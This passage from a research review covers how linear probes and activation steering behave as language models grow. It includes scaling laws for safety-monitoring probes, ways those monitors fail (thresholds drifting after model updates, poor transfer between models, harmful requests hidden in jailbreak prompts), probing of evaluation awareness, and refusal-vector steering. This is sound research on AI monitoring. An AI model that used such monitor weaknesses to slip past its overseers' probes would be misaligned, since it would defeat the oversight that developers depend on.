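| 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 33% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 96% |
| 3 billion | 0.79 | 97% |
| 7 billion | 0.69 | 56% |
| 14 billion | 0.75 | 2% |
| 32 billion | 0.73 | 3% |

AUROC neither rose steadily with model size nor jumped at a threshold. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion parameters to 0.59 at 27 billion, and the highest score among all 11 models was 0.87, from Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The power law in the earlier study may have come from comparing different model families at a few sizes each.

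Probing every model at the same relative depth could make a concept seem to appear or disappear with size when only its best layer has moved. Ravulapalli and Chadha's main comparison used a fixed middle layer, and Li and Kim always used the last one. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. A simpler possibility is that the first layers mostly carry information about individual words, and that the probe detects the style of test questions.

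### Three reasons a probe can fail

When a linear probe fails to find a concept in a small model, the model may not compute the concept at all, it may represent the concept in a form or place that the probe can't read, or the researchers may have had too few labelled examples to find the right direction. Testing each explanation takes a different experiment.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
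|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't compute the concept | Change only the concept in the prompt and compare the outputs; then copy activations from one run into the other | The concept makes no difference to the output, and neither do the copied activations |
| The probe can't read the form or place | Train nonlinear probes, and linear ones at other layers and tokens | One of these succeeds |
| The probe had too few labels | Refit the same probe with more and more labels | Accuracy keeps rising |

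A linear probe can miss a concept that depends on two features together. Suppose a model has one direction for feature A and a perpendicular one for feature B, and the concept is "exactly one of A and B is active". The concept is present when the readings for A and B are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and absent when they are (0, 0) or (1, 1). No straight line separates these two groups, so a linear probe fails, though a simple nonlinear one would succeed.

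However, a powerful enough nonlinear probe could compute the concept itself from activations that merely record the prompt's words, since those words usually contain everything needed to work it out. This is why the first experiment in the table copies activations between runs, a method called activation patching. Manek says that patching or ablation, which removes activations, is needed to tell whether a late layer computes evaluation awareness or only makes it linearly readable.

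In at least one case, a probe missed something that the model used. One of the six states that Li and colleagues studied contrasts an opening that requests a precise, factual answer with one that invites creative exploration of the topic. In the 0.6B model, the probe was at chance, yet the model's answers differed clearly, scoring 2.68 for directness after the request for precision and 0.66 after the invitation to explore. The last token of the prompt may not have carried the information, because attention lets the model look back at the opening while it writes.

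Grammaticality is less clear. All 25 models, including the smallest, Pythia-14M, gave grammatical sentences higher probability than matched ungrammatical ones more often than chance. So Pythia-14M had some relevant information, although probes mostly failed on it. But it might have learned which words tend to occur together without representing grammaticality. When Li and Kim scored probes on the same sentence pairs, the probes did up to 13 points worse than the probabilities in small models and up to 7 points better in some larger ones.

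Ravulapalli and Chadha's results show how much a probe's training can matter. On trials where the fully trained 1.4B model answered wrongly, one probe picked the right task 95% of the time. Another did so only 14% of the time, which is below the baseline. This second probe read the final layer, had 20 training examples for each possible task and faced prompts with different wording. If we had only its results, the model would seem to lack information that it clearly carries.

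Both probe implementations worked in the 1.4B model but failed in the 410M model. This makes a general fault in the probes less likely, but reading the concept in the smaller model might require more labels or a nonlinear readout. Asking the model about the concept would help only if it answered well, because failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent. When Manek asked Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation, they scored at or slightly below chance, even though probes could read the distinction.

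### Are these concepts rare ones?

In the toy model, a network below its critical width tends to drop the rarest features. If language models behave the same way, rarer concepts would become linearly readable only at larger sizes. Below that size, training a probe on more labels wouldn't help, because the vector for a dropped feature is close to zero. The probe could detect the concept only through other features that usually occur with it.

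None of these studies tested the idea, because none measured how often the concept it studied occurs in training text. Li and Kim propose a related check for future work, on whether the statistics of the training data predict which grammatical errors probes can't detect. This check is possible for the Pythia and OLMo models because their training text is public.

Rarity explains some of the cases badly. The difference between grammatical and ungrammatical text is not rare, though particular constructions can be. In the binding task, the pairings are new in every prompt, so their frequency in the training text can't explain the result. The model has to work them out from the context, and a limit on what its layers can compute seems a more natural explanation than a limit on storage. Rarity explains the results on factual knowledge better, since many facts about people got a dedicated neuron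 only in the larger Pythia models, but a dedicated neuron is a stricter requirement than a readable direction.

A fair test would use concepts of the same kind that differ in frequency, such as facts about well-known and obscure cities, in every Pythia model size. Researchers would give every probe the same number of labels, search all layers and record the distance between the two curves instead of accuracy. If networks drop rare features first, the distance should stay near zero until the model reaches a certain size, which should be larger for rarer concepts, however many labels the probe gets. If interference is the main obstacle, the distance should be above zero even in the smallest model and grow smoothly with model size.

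## How does the reliability of a linear probe change with model size?

New probes trained on larger models usually make fewer errors and need fewer labelled examples. The improvement is gradual and varies a lot between model families and concepts. Reusing a trained probe on a different model is riskier, because its threshold for flagging inputs can fail even when the probe still ranks them correctly.

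*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the most thorough measurements of how probes improve with model size. Developers use probes to monitor language models while they run, because the model has already computed the activations and reading them takes almost no extra compute. Wu and Wei wanted to predict how well a probe would work on a new model before anyone trained it.

### Six datasets without giveaway words

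Public safety datasets are a poor test because their wording often reveals the label. On 14 of them, a classifier using only word counts had AUROCs from 0.70 to 1.00. With 32 labeled examples, a probe reached 0.90 or more on half of these datasets, which leaves little room to see improvement.

Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets of up to a million labelled examples each. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. In one pair from the truth dataset, Bruce Darnell served either in the United States Army (true) or in the Marine Corps (false). The sycophancy dataset turns such claims into conversations in which an assistant agrees with the user. The policy dataset pairs the same content with a rule it breaks and a rule it doesn't, and the general harm dataset pairs harmful requests with nearly identical harmless ones. The last two hide those requests in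 jailbreak prompts and in documents that an AI agent reads, respectively.

Wu and Wei tested 20 base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The models came from five families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes on each model with ten different numbers of labels, from 32 to a million, and scored them on 36,000 separate examples.

They used two types of probe. The last-token probe is an ordinary linear probe that reads one layer at the last token of the prompt. The other, CC++, scores every token with a weighted sum of the activations in all layers, smooths these scores along the text and keeps the highest. For Qwen2.5-7B, CC++ has 100,352 weights and the last-token probe has 3,584.

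### A power law in model size

Wu and Wei defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC, so guessing gives an error of 0.5. With a million labels on the truth dataset, the error of CC++ fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5-72B. All seven sizes were within 0.012 of the curve

E(N) = A N^(−α), with A = 0.15 and α = 0.22,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size reduces the error by about 14%. There is no size in this range at which truth suddenly becomes readable, and no sign that the improvement is coming to an end.

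A probe with an error of 0.056 can still miss many false statements, because a monitor usually has to keep false alarms rare. Suppose the scores of true and false statements form two bell curves of equal width, and we set the threshold so that only 1% of true statements raise an alarm. The probe on the 72B model would then catch about 47% of false statements, and the one on the 0.5B model about 15%. Wu and Wei also fitted their laws to the share of cases that probes miss at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the fits were about as close as those for the error.

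### How many labels a probe needs

The formula above gives the floor that a probe approaches when it has plenty of labels. For D labels, Wu and Wei's second law is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with B = 3,400.

With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. When D equals B/√N, the fraction is ½ and the error is halfway between 0.5 and its floor. A larger model therefore has a lower floor and needs fewer labels to get close to it. The table gives the predicted errors for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

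| Labels | Predicted error, 7B | Predicted error, 72B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

With 1,000 labels, the 7B probe has made less than half of its possible improvement, while the 72B probe has made about 70% of its own and has a lower error floor. With a million labels, both have nearly reached their floors and the gap between them is much smaller. Comparing model sizes with only a few hundred labels per probe will therefore exaggerate the advantage that large models would have with unlimited labels.

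The second law is approximate. It uses one constant for all seven models, and its error on individual measurements averages 0.03 and is at most 0.115. We can see the effect of this approximation by solving the law for the number of labels needed to reach a given error and comparing the answer with the measured learning curves.

| Model | Target error | Labels needed by the law | Labels needed in the measurements |
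|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.20 | 3,600 | 6,200 |
| 7B | 0.15 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| 72B | 0.20 | 850 | 480 |
| 72B | 0.15 | 1,500 | 790 |

The law underestimates the probe's error on the 7B model and overestimates it on the 72B model. With 1,000 labels, the error on the 72B model was already below 0.15, but the law predicted 0.18.

Larger models sometimes needed more labels. To reach an error of 0.15 on truth, the 7B model needed about twice as many labels as the 3B model, and the 32B model needed nearly twice as many as the 14B model. The 32B model has more layers than the 14B model but the same width, which might partly explain why it needed more labels. The same explanation can't apply to the 7B model, which is much wider than the 3B model.

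The last-token probe needs fewer labels than CC++ to approach its floor, but CC++ usually has the lower floor. For the 32B model, the laws predicted that CC++ would overtake the last-token probe at 9,300 labels, and it did at about 9,100. Replacing the last-token probe with a small nonlinear network made almost no difference on average, even with a million labels, so those activations don't seem to encode truth in a nonlinear form that a linear probe misses.

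The choice of layer also affects comparisons between model sizes. The best layer for the last-token probe was always 64% to 80% of the way through the model. Probing the final layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the 0.5B model but by only 0.018 in the 72B model. A study that always probes the final layer will therefore overstate the benefit of size.

### Families and tasks differ more than sizes

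Both laws fitted the other four families, but with different constants. The next table uses the CC++ results on truth to show what the fits imply for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Family | Sizes tested | Reduction in error per doubling of size | Floor at 8B | Labels to get halfway to the floor at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 24% | 0.06 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 21% | 0.07 | 440 |
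| Ministral-3 | 3 | 7% | 0.09 | 510 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 14% | 0.09 | 1,200 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 11% | 0.11 | 1,000 |

By these fits, an 8B model from the Qwen3.5 family would have about the same floor as Qwen2.5-72B, so switching to a newer family can help as much as a ninefold increase in size. The slopes are uncertain for families with a narrow range of sizes, such as Ministral-3, whose largest model is less than four times the size of its smallest. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest.

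The benefit of size also depends on the task. In Qwen2.5, each doubling of model size reduced the probe's error by 25% on general harm and on sycophancy but by only 11% on policy violations. In Gemma-4, the reduction on policy violations was less than 3%. The policy-violation labels might be the problem, because they mix human votes with the judgements of language models.

### Predicting the next model up

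Such laws are useful because they can be fitted to small models and extrapolated to larger ones. Wu and Wei did this for model families with at least four sizes, predicting the error at the next size up from three or more smaller ones. Of their 72 predictions with the largest number of labels, 72% were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. Extrapolating in a straight line from the two preceding sizes put 54% within 0.02.

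These figures describe the floor. Predictions of the whole learning curve were worse, with 47% of 702 within 0.02. A tolerance of 0.02 is also generous when the error is only 0.06. By a stricter test, which requires a prediction to be within 25% of the measured error, the law was right 72% of the time. Assuming that the next model would be no better than the last was right 49% of the time, so the law does improve on that assumption, but neighbouring sizes don't differ much anyway.

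The law's advantage over this simple rule is larger when extrapolating further. Fitted to Qwen2.5 models of up to 3B, the law predicted the floors of the 32B and 72B models within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for assuming no improvement. For whole learning curves, the law's success rate fell to 39%.

Wu and Wei also used the laws to decide whether to collect more labels or switch to a larger model, and picked the option that needed less computation in 33 of 45 cases. They counted only computation, measured as parameters multiplied by labels. In practice, a label from an expert may cost far more than the computation, which would favour the larger model more often.

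### Why does the error fall?

Reduced interference may be one reason probes improve with model size, but they improve more slowly than the toy model would suggest. If the number of active features stayed the same, the distance between the two bell curves would grow as the square root of the width. Qwen2.5-72B is about nine times as wide as Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the distance should roughly triple. The measured errors correspond to an increase from about 1.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, a factor of 1.7. This conversion is rough because CC++ combines many tokens and layers. Larger models may have more features active at once, which would add interference and offset some of the benefit of the extra width.

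Probe error may also fall with size because larger models know more. A small model may never have learned which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in, and a probe can't detect a fact the model never learned. The sycophancy dataset partly controls for this, because Wu and Wei built it only from claims that a 0.5B chat model had judged correctly, though some of those judgements were probably lucky guesses. Error still fell faster with size on that dataset than on the truth dataset, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the full explanation.

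Probe error also depends on training, even when model size stays the same. For the last-token probe on OLMo-3 7B, the error on truth fell from 0.286 after the first 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released model. Further training to turn base models into assistants also reduced error, by 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5 at 100,000 labels. Laws fitted to the base models overestimated the error of the assistant versions in all 56 cases. This limits the laws' direct use, because the models that companies monitor are nearly always assistants.

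The size of a mixture-of-experts model can mean its total number of parameters or the smaller number active on each token. A Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, had a probe error of 0.044. The law for ordinary Qwen3.5 models predicts an error of 0.028 from the total and 0.089 from the active number. On a logarithmic scale, the measured error is closer to the prediction from the total, and the same was true of a Gemma-4 mixture-of-experts model. Wu and Wei leave open which number the formula should use.

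Low probe error also doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe decodes. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, could decode nearly every arithmetic concept they looked for in three models, but only 46 of 1,330 cases passed all their tests, which included checking whether the representation affected the model's answer.

### Copying a probe to another model

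Wu and Wei trained a new probe for every model, so their laws don't show whether a probe trained on one model works on another. Like an autoencoder, a probe can't run on a model of a different width.

Having the same width doesn't guarantee that a probe will transfer between models either. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, so a probe for one can run on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for trivia tasks had an average AUROC of 0.97 on their own model but 0.48, no better than guessing, when copied to the other. This fits the apparently random rotations that McCann found between copies of a small model. Describing activations relative to 300 shared reference inputs, instead of by their raw coordinates, raised the average for copied probes to 0.94.

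A learned translation between models of different sizes can also let a probe trained on one work on another. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained a probe for positive and negative sentiment on Pythia-70m and transferred it to Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using 2,000 unlabelled pairs of activations to align the models. The probe kept 98.5% and 98.9% of the AUROC of probes trained directly on the larger models. This measure makes the transfer look better than it was, since a probe that guesses at random would still keep at least half. The test also covered only sentiment, which is an easy concept, and models smaller than any that Wu and Wei tested.

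Probes for harder concepts may not transfer as well between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that small probes transferred from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on those about code and language. Retraining the probes on the larger model with the same features fixed this, so the problem was the probes' weights rather than the features.

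Copying a probe from one model to another works much better when one model was derived from the other. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to an assistant version of each model and to a version trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

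A rotation of 30 degrees should weaken a probe only slightly. If nothing else changes, the old direction keeps 87% of the separation (the cosine of the angle), which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. On the reasoning models, the old probes did better than this, keeping 88% to 98% of the separation. The angle didn't predict which probes would do worse, so testing a probe on the new model is better than comparing directions.

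### Thresholds after an update

AUROC doesn't measure whether a monitor's old alarm threshold is still right. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with an updated version of the same size, without changing the probes or thresholds.

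The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 main comparisons. The worst case was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to its assistant version, where false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts while AUROC fell by only 0.006. In one comparison, between an assistant version of Mistral-7B and its next update, the probe instead caught fewer harmful prompts. The share it caught fell from 74% to 37%, and again AUROC barely changed.

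Such failures can happen even when the probe distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts as well as before. If an update raises the scores of both kinds of prompt by the same amount, their ranking stays the same but more of both exceed the threshold. The table shows this effect when the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold initially flags 1% of them.

| Change in the scores of harmless prompts | False-alarm rate |
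|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Up by half a standard deviation | 3.4% |
| Up by one standard deviation | 9.2% |
| Up by one standard deviation and 20% more spread out | 13.5% |
| Down by half a standard deviation | 0.2% |

Shire and Kim found that changes in the average and spread of the scores accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases.

Resetting the probe's threshold after an update takes little work and no new labels. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the new threshold at the top 1% of scores, which brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate in the nine comparisons where they tested it. With 1,000 prompts, however, the threshold depends on only about ten of the highest scores. Resetting it also can't improve the probe itself. After the worst update, the probe caught 35% of harmful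 prompts at the restored false-alarm rate, compared with 40% before.

Most of the failures followed updates from base to assistant versions, but Shire and Kim caution that the prompts in those comparisons were also formatted differently. They didn't test changes in model size. A developer who moves to a larger model needs a new probe and therefore a new threshold, but may wrongly assume that the old false-alarm rate still applies.

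### Unfamiliar inputs

A probe can also fail when the inputs change but the model doesn't. Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts whose safe requests, such as how to kill a Python process, were written to contain alarming words. He then tested them on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts along with harmless ones that sound dangerous. The table gives the results for the base models. The last column uses a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

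| Model | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | Toxic OR-Bench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.88 | 0.75 | 29% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.67 | 35% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.93 | 0.84 | 29% | 34% |

The 32B model had the highest AUROC on both sets, but performance didn't improve steadily with size. The 14B model did worse than the 7B model on OR-Bench and flagged more harmless prompts. At the probe's default threshold, the 32B model flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the 7B model. A text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.64 on OR-Bench, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B did barely better. The four models differ in training as well as size, which makes any trend with size hard to see.

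Thresholds transferred poorly between datasets at every model size. Even with the 32B model, a threshold that caught nine in ten unsafe prompts from one dataset caught only about a third of the toxic prompts from the other. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a similar problem with probes that estimate whether a conversation is high-stakes. The estimated probabilities matched GPT-4o's judgements better on some datasets than on others, and the match was particularly poor for conversations about mental health.

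Earlier results are mixed on whether probes handle unfamiliar inputs better in larger models. Larger models helped probes for truth, but above 14 billion parameters they did not help the probes of Li, Bai and colleagues. Wu and Wei's scaling laws can't settle the question, because they trained and tested each probe on examples from the same dataset. Researchers could use those datasets to settle it by training a probe on the plain harmful requests, testing it on the same kind of requests hidden inside jailbreak prompts, and repeating this at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5.

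## Does activation steering weaken as models grow?

The evidence doesn't show that steering weakens as models grow, but it can't rule out a moderate decline. Studies that applied the same settings to models of different sizes disagree about the direction of the trend. When researchers adjusted the steering strength and layer for each model, steering worked at every size from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend.

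### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The most common method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), starts from pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, used pairs about refusal. In one pair, the user asks for help stealing money, and the two possible answers are a refusal and a list of tips. The researchers run both versions through the model and record the activation vector of the last token at every layer. For N pairs, the steering vector at a given layer is

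v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ is the activation with the refusal and hᵢ⁻ the activation with the tips. Subtracting removes what the two versions share, such as the topic of theft, and averaging reduces the effect of accidental differences in wording.

While the model generates text, researchers add the vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive coefficient α pushes the model towards refusing, and a negative one pushes it away from refusing. The operating point is the combination of layer and strength.

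Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the target behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. In general, the behaviour became more pronounced at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. At the same strength, one model might therefore be near its peak while another is well past it.

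### Weaker steering in larger Llama models

Ali and colleagues steered the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tried every layer in turn and measured how much the probability of choosing the refusal changed. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the model, and its largest effect fell with size. They fitted the curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions.

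| Parameters | Peak effect according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.208 |
| 13 billion | 0.091 |
| 70 billion | 0.081 |

The curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to three models. Such a curve can pass exactly through almost any three falling values, so the fit is no evidence that the decline is exponential. The curve also predicts y = 1.66 for a model with 1 billion parameters, which is impossible if y is a change in probability.

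Nearly all of the decline is between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A fivefold increase from 13 billion lowers the effect by only about 0.01. The study covers one behaviour. Ali and colleagues left stronger vectors for future work, and the larger models might have needed them.

### Two sizes of OLMo and Gemma

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, compared OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They steered each model towards four kinds of bad behaviour: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers unfaithful to a source document. They built steering vectors in four ways, each from 128 pairs, and applied them at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0.

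The responses were scored on how well they showed the behaviour, how coherent they were and how varied their vocabulary was. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low, was negatively correlated with model size in 14 of the 16 combinations of behaviour and method. In paired tests, the 7B model was significantly better in eight combinations and the 32B model in two.

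With only two sizes, a negative correlation means only that the 7B model scored higher. The 16 combinations also aren't independent, because they all compare the same two models.

A bigger problem is that the same strength setting may not steer both models equally. Deshpande and colleagues steered every layer at once, which meant 64 layers in the 32B model and 32 in the 7B model. If the larger model's activation vectors are longer, each change was also smaller relative to them. We can't tell whether the larger model received too much steering or too little, and either could lower its score. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion about size to OLMo.

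In a comparison of Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, one steering method scored higher on the larger model and another scored lower. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, multiplied a score for the target behaviour by one for coherence and averaged the results over nine goals. The average for plain CAA rose from 0.22 in the smaller model to 0.27 in the larger one, while the average for their own method, which builds vectors from sparse autoencoder latents, fell from 0.47 to 0.40. They steered both models at layer 12, which is 46% of the way through the 2B model but only 29% through the 9B model.

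### More steerable concepts in larger Pythia models

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports the opposite trend for five Pythia models. Billa steered 23 concepts with two possible answers, such as whether a place is in Europe or Asia, by adding the difference between the average activations for the two answers.

| Parameters | Concepts counted as steerable | Average change in the target's probability |
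|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 5 of 23 | 0.011 |
| 410 million | 6 of 23 | 0.038 |
| 1 billion | 7 of 23 | 0.022 |
| 2.8 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.030 |
| 6.9 billion | 9 of 23 | 0.037 |

Billa's count of steerable concepts rises with model size, but it is based on the logit lens, not on successful steering. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer to see which token the model would predict from there. A concept counted as steerable if, at some layer, this prediction was right for more than 10% of prompts.

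The measured effect of steering, in the last column, more than triples from the smallest model to the largest, but the 410M model did as well as the 6.9B one. The logit lens also predicted this effect less well in small models, with a rank correlation of 0.42 at 160 million parameters and 0.86 at 6.9 billion. The count therefore mostly shows that more concepts line up with the output matrix in larger models.

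Billa's results depended heavily on which layer he steered. To make Gemma 2 2B complete sentences about London with "Paris", he had to steer at layer 22 of 26, and the same method had no effect at the middle layer. The refusal vectors of Ali and colleagues worked best before the middle layer. No single relative depth suits every concept, so steering every model at the same relative depth could make steering look weak only because the layer was poorly chosen.

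### The same coefficient is a different push in each model

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined this problem directly in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, testing 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main comparison was among five Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

They built a vector for a concept such as Paris by averaging activations over a few sentences about the city and subtracting the average over neutral sentences. They then added it while the model read a neutral prompt, such as one beginning "My favourite". Steering seemed to get steadily stronger with model size when they made a common set of choices: a raw vector, the same coefficient and layer for every model, and the probability of the target's first token as the measure.

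However, raw coefficients aren't comparable across models, because the steering vector's length ranged from 12% to 27% of the activation vector's length, with no clear relation to model size. A coefficient of 2 therefore displaces the activations by 24% of their length in one model and 54% in another. Displacing them by 25% in both would take coefficients of about 2.1 and 0.9.

The share matters because transformer layers usually rescale the activation vector to a standard length before they read it. A push of length 10 changes what the next layer reads much more if the activation vector has length 50 than if it has length 200. Wu and colleagues therefore used

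h′ = h + c‖h‖d̂

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector and d̂ is the steering direction rescaled to length 1. With c = 0.25, the push is a quarter as long as the activation vector in every model. This makes the sizes of the pushes comparable, though, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, pushes of the same relative size may not have the same effect on what each model computes.

### Checking that the direction matters

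A large enough push in any direction changes a model's output, so a change alone doesn't show that a steering vector represents the concept. Wu and colleagues measured how much steering raised the log-probability of words related to the target concept, such as "Paris" and "Eiffel", relative to words related to a matched control, such as Tokyo. A concept passed if its own direction raised this difference, the control's direction lowered it and random directions did neither.

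Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used similar controls on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first was a random direction of the same length. The second was a vector built from the same examples with their labels shuffled to remove the contrast. The third was a direction that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector did. The real vectors clearly outperformed all three.

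### Choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts

When every model was steered two-thirds of the way through with c = 1, the share of concepts that passed varied erratically with model size. Wu and colleagues then searched for the best layer and strength for each model. They split 24 concepts into four groups, chose the best combination using three groups and scored it on the fourth, repeating this until each group had been scored. Held-out scoring matters because the combination that does best out of many on one set of concepts is partly lucky and will usually do worse on new concepts.

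| Qwen3 model | Share passing at the fixed point | Share passing with a held-out choice | Average held-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The effect in the last column is the change in the log-probability difference between target and control words. It was significantly above zero at every model size. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every model, so the fixed point was too early for all of them. The best strength varied more between models than the best layer did.

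Raj shows that carefully chosen steering settings can fail on new data. He picked the layer that steered best, then the strength that had the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a set limit. He then tested both, unchanged, on new questions. With a limit of 1 percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings still had a clear effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 72.7% did. A study that chooses and scores settings on the same data will therefore overstate how well steering works, possibly by different amounts at different model sizes.

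### How strong is the evidence for no trend?

Wu and colleagues regressed the held-out steering effect on model size and found that the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the full range, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, that is a rise of about 1.4, compared with an average effect of 12. The upper end of the interval would give a rise of about 3.3. They say the test has too little power to exclude moderate upward slopes, and they don't claim that steering is equally effective at all sizes.

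The interval understates the uncertainty because it comes from resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models. It therefore doesn't reflect how much the result depends on which models were tested. The five averages in the table rise and fall with no obvious pattern. A simple regression on those averages gives nearly the same slope, +0.30, but an interval from about −3.7 to +4.3. Five separately trained models are too few to distinguish a moderate trend in either direction from random variation.

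Their results for larger models add to the doubt. Steering had a significant effect in all five models with 24 billion parameters or more, but the effect was often weaker than in smaller models from the same family. The effect was 4.9 in Qwen3-32B, and including that model in the regression would change the slope from +0.30 to about −0.70. In the Llama models, it was between 11 and 13 at 1 to 8 billion parameters but 4.5 at 70 billion. But in Gemma 2, it rose slightly, from 21.0 at 9 billion to 22.9 at 27 billion.

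Wu and colleagues don't infer a trend from these figures, because they searched fewer layers and strengths for the large models and ran them in a compressed form. Compression probably didn't cause the drops, since Qwen3-32B gave similar results with and without it, but the coarser search could have missed the best strength. The drops are still the best remaining reason to suspect that steering weakens in large models, because they come from measurements that put steering strength on a common scale.

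It is also unclear which correction removed the apparent rise. Wu and colleagues tested raw and relative strengths at fixed and held-out operating points, using their log-probability measure throughout. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend, not even raw strengths at a fixed point, where the slope was +0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62. Changing the measure therefore seems to have been enough to remove the rise. The differences in push size had no clear relation to model size, so they can't explain a steady rise by themselves.

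The choice of measure matters because the same change in a token's odds can change its probability by very different amounts, depending on the starting probability. If steering multiplies the odds by 20, a probability of 0.1% rises to about 2%, 1% to 17%, and 95% to 99.7%. If larger models give the target token a higher probability before steering, the change in probability can grow or shrink with model size even when the effect on the odds stays the same.

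### What each study kept the same

| Study | Sizes | Strength | Layer | Result for larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Vector at its average length | Best of all layers | Weaker |
| Deshpande and colleagues | OLMo-2, 7B and 32B | Same ten coefficients | All layers at once | Mostly worse |
| Soo and colleagues | Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | Vectors of length 1 before scaling | Layer 12 | Depends on the method |
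| Billa | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | Vector at its own length | Each layer tested | More concepts readable, uneven effect |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Share of activation length | Chosen on other concepts | No clear trend |

The first four studies didn't set steering strength as a fixed fraction of the activation vector's norm, so relative strength may have varied with model size. Ali and colleagues and Billa measured changes in probability, while Deshpande and colleagues and Soo and colleagues included coherence in their scores. On scores that include coherence, a larger model could respond more strongly to steering and still score lower if its text deteriorated sooner.

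The studies' results could therefore all be correct for their own set-ups. For example, a refusal vector at its natural length may change the behaviour of Llama 2 70B less than that of the 7B model. This matters to a developer who reuses the same method, but it doesn't show that the larger model is harder to steer. To test that, researchers would need to find the best strength and layer for each size and compare the results within a family such as Pythia, whose models differ in little besides size.

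### Do later layers drown out the vector?

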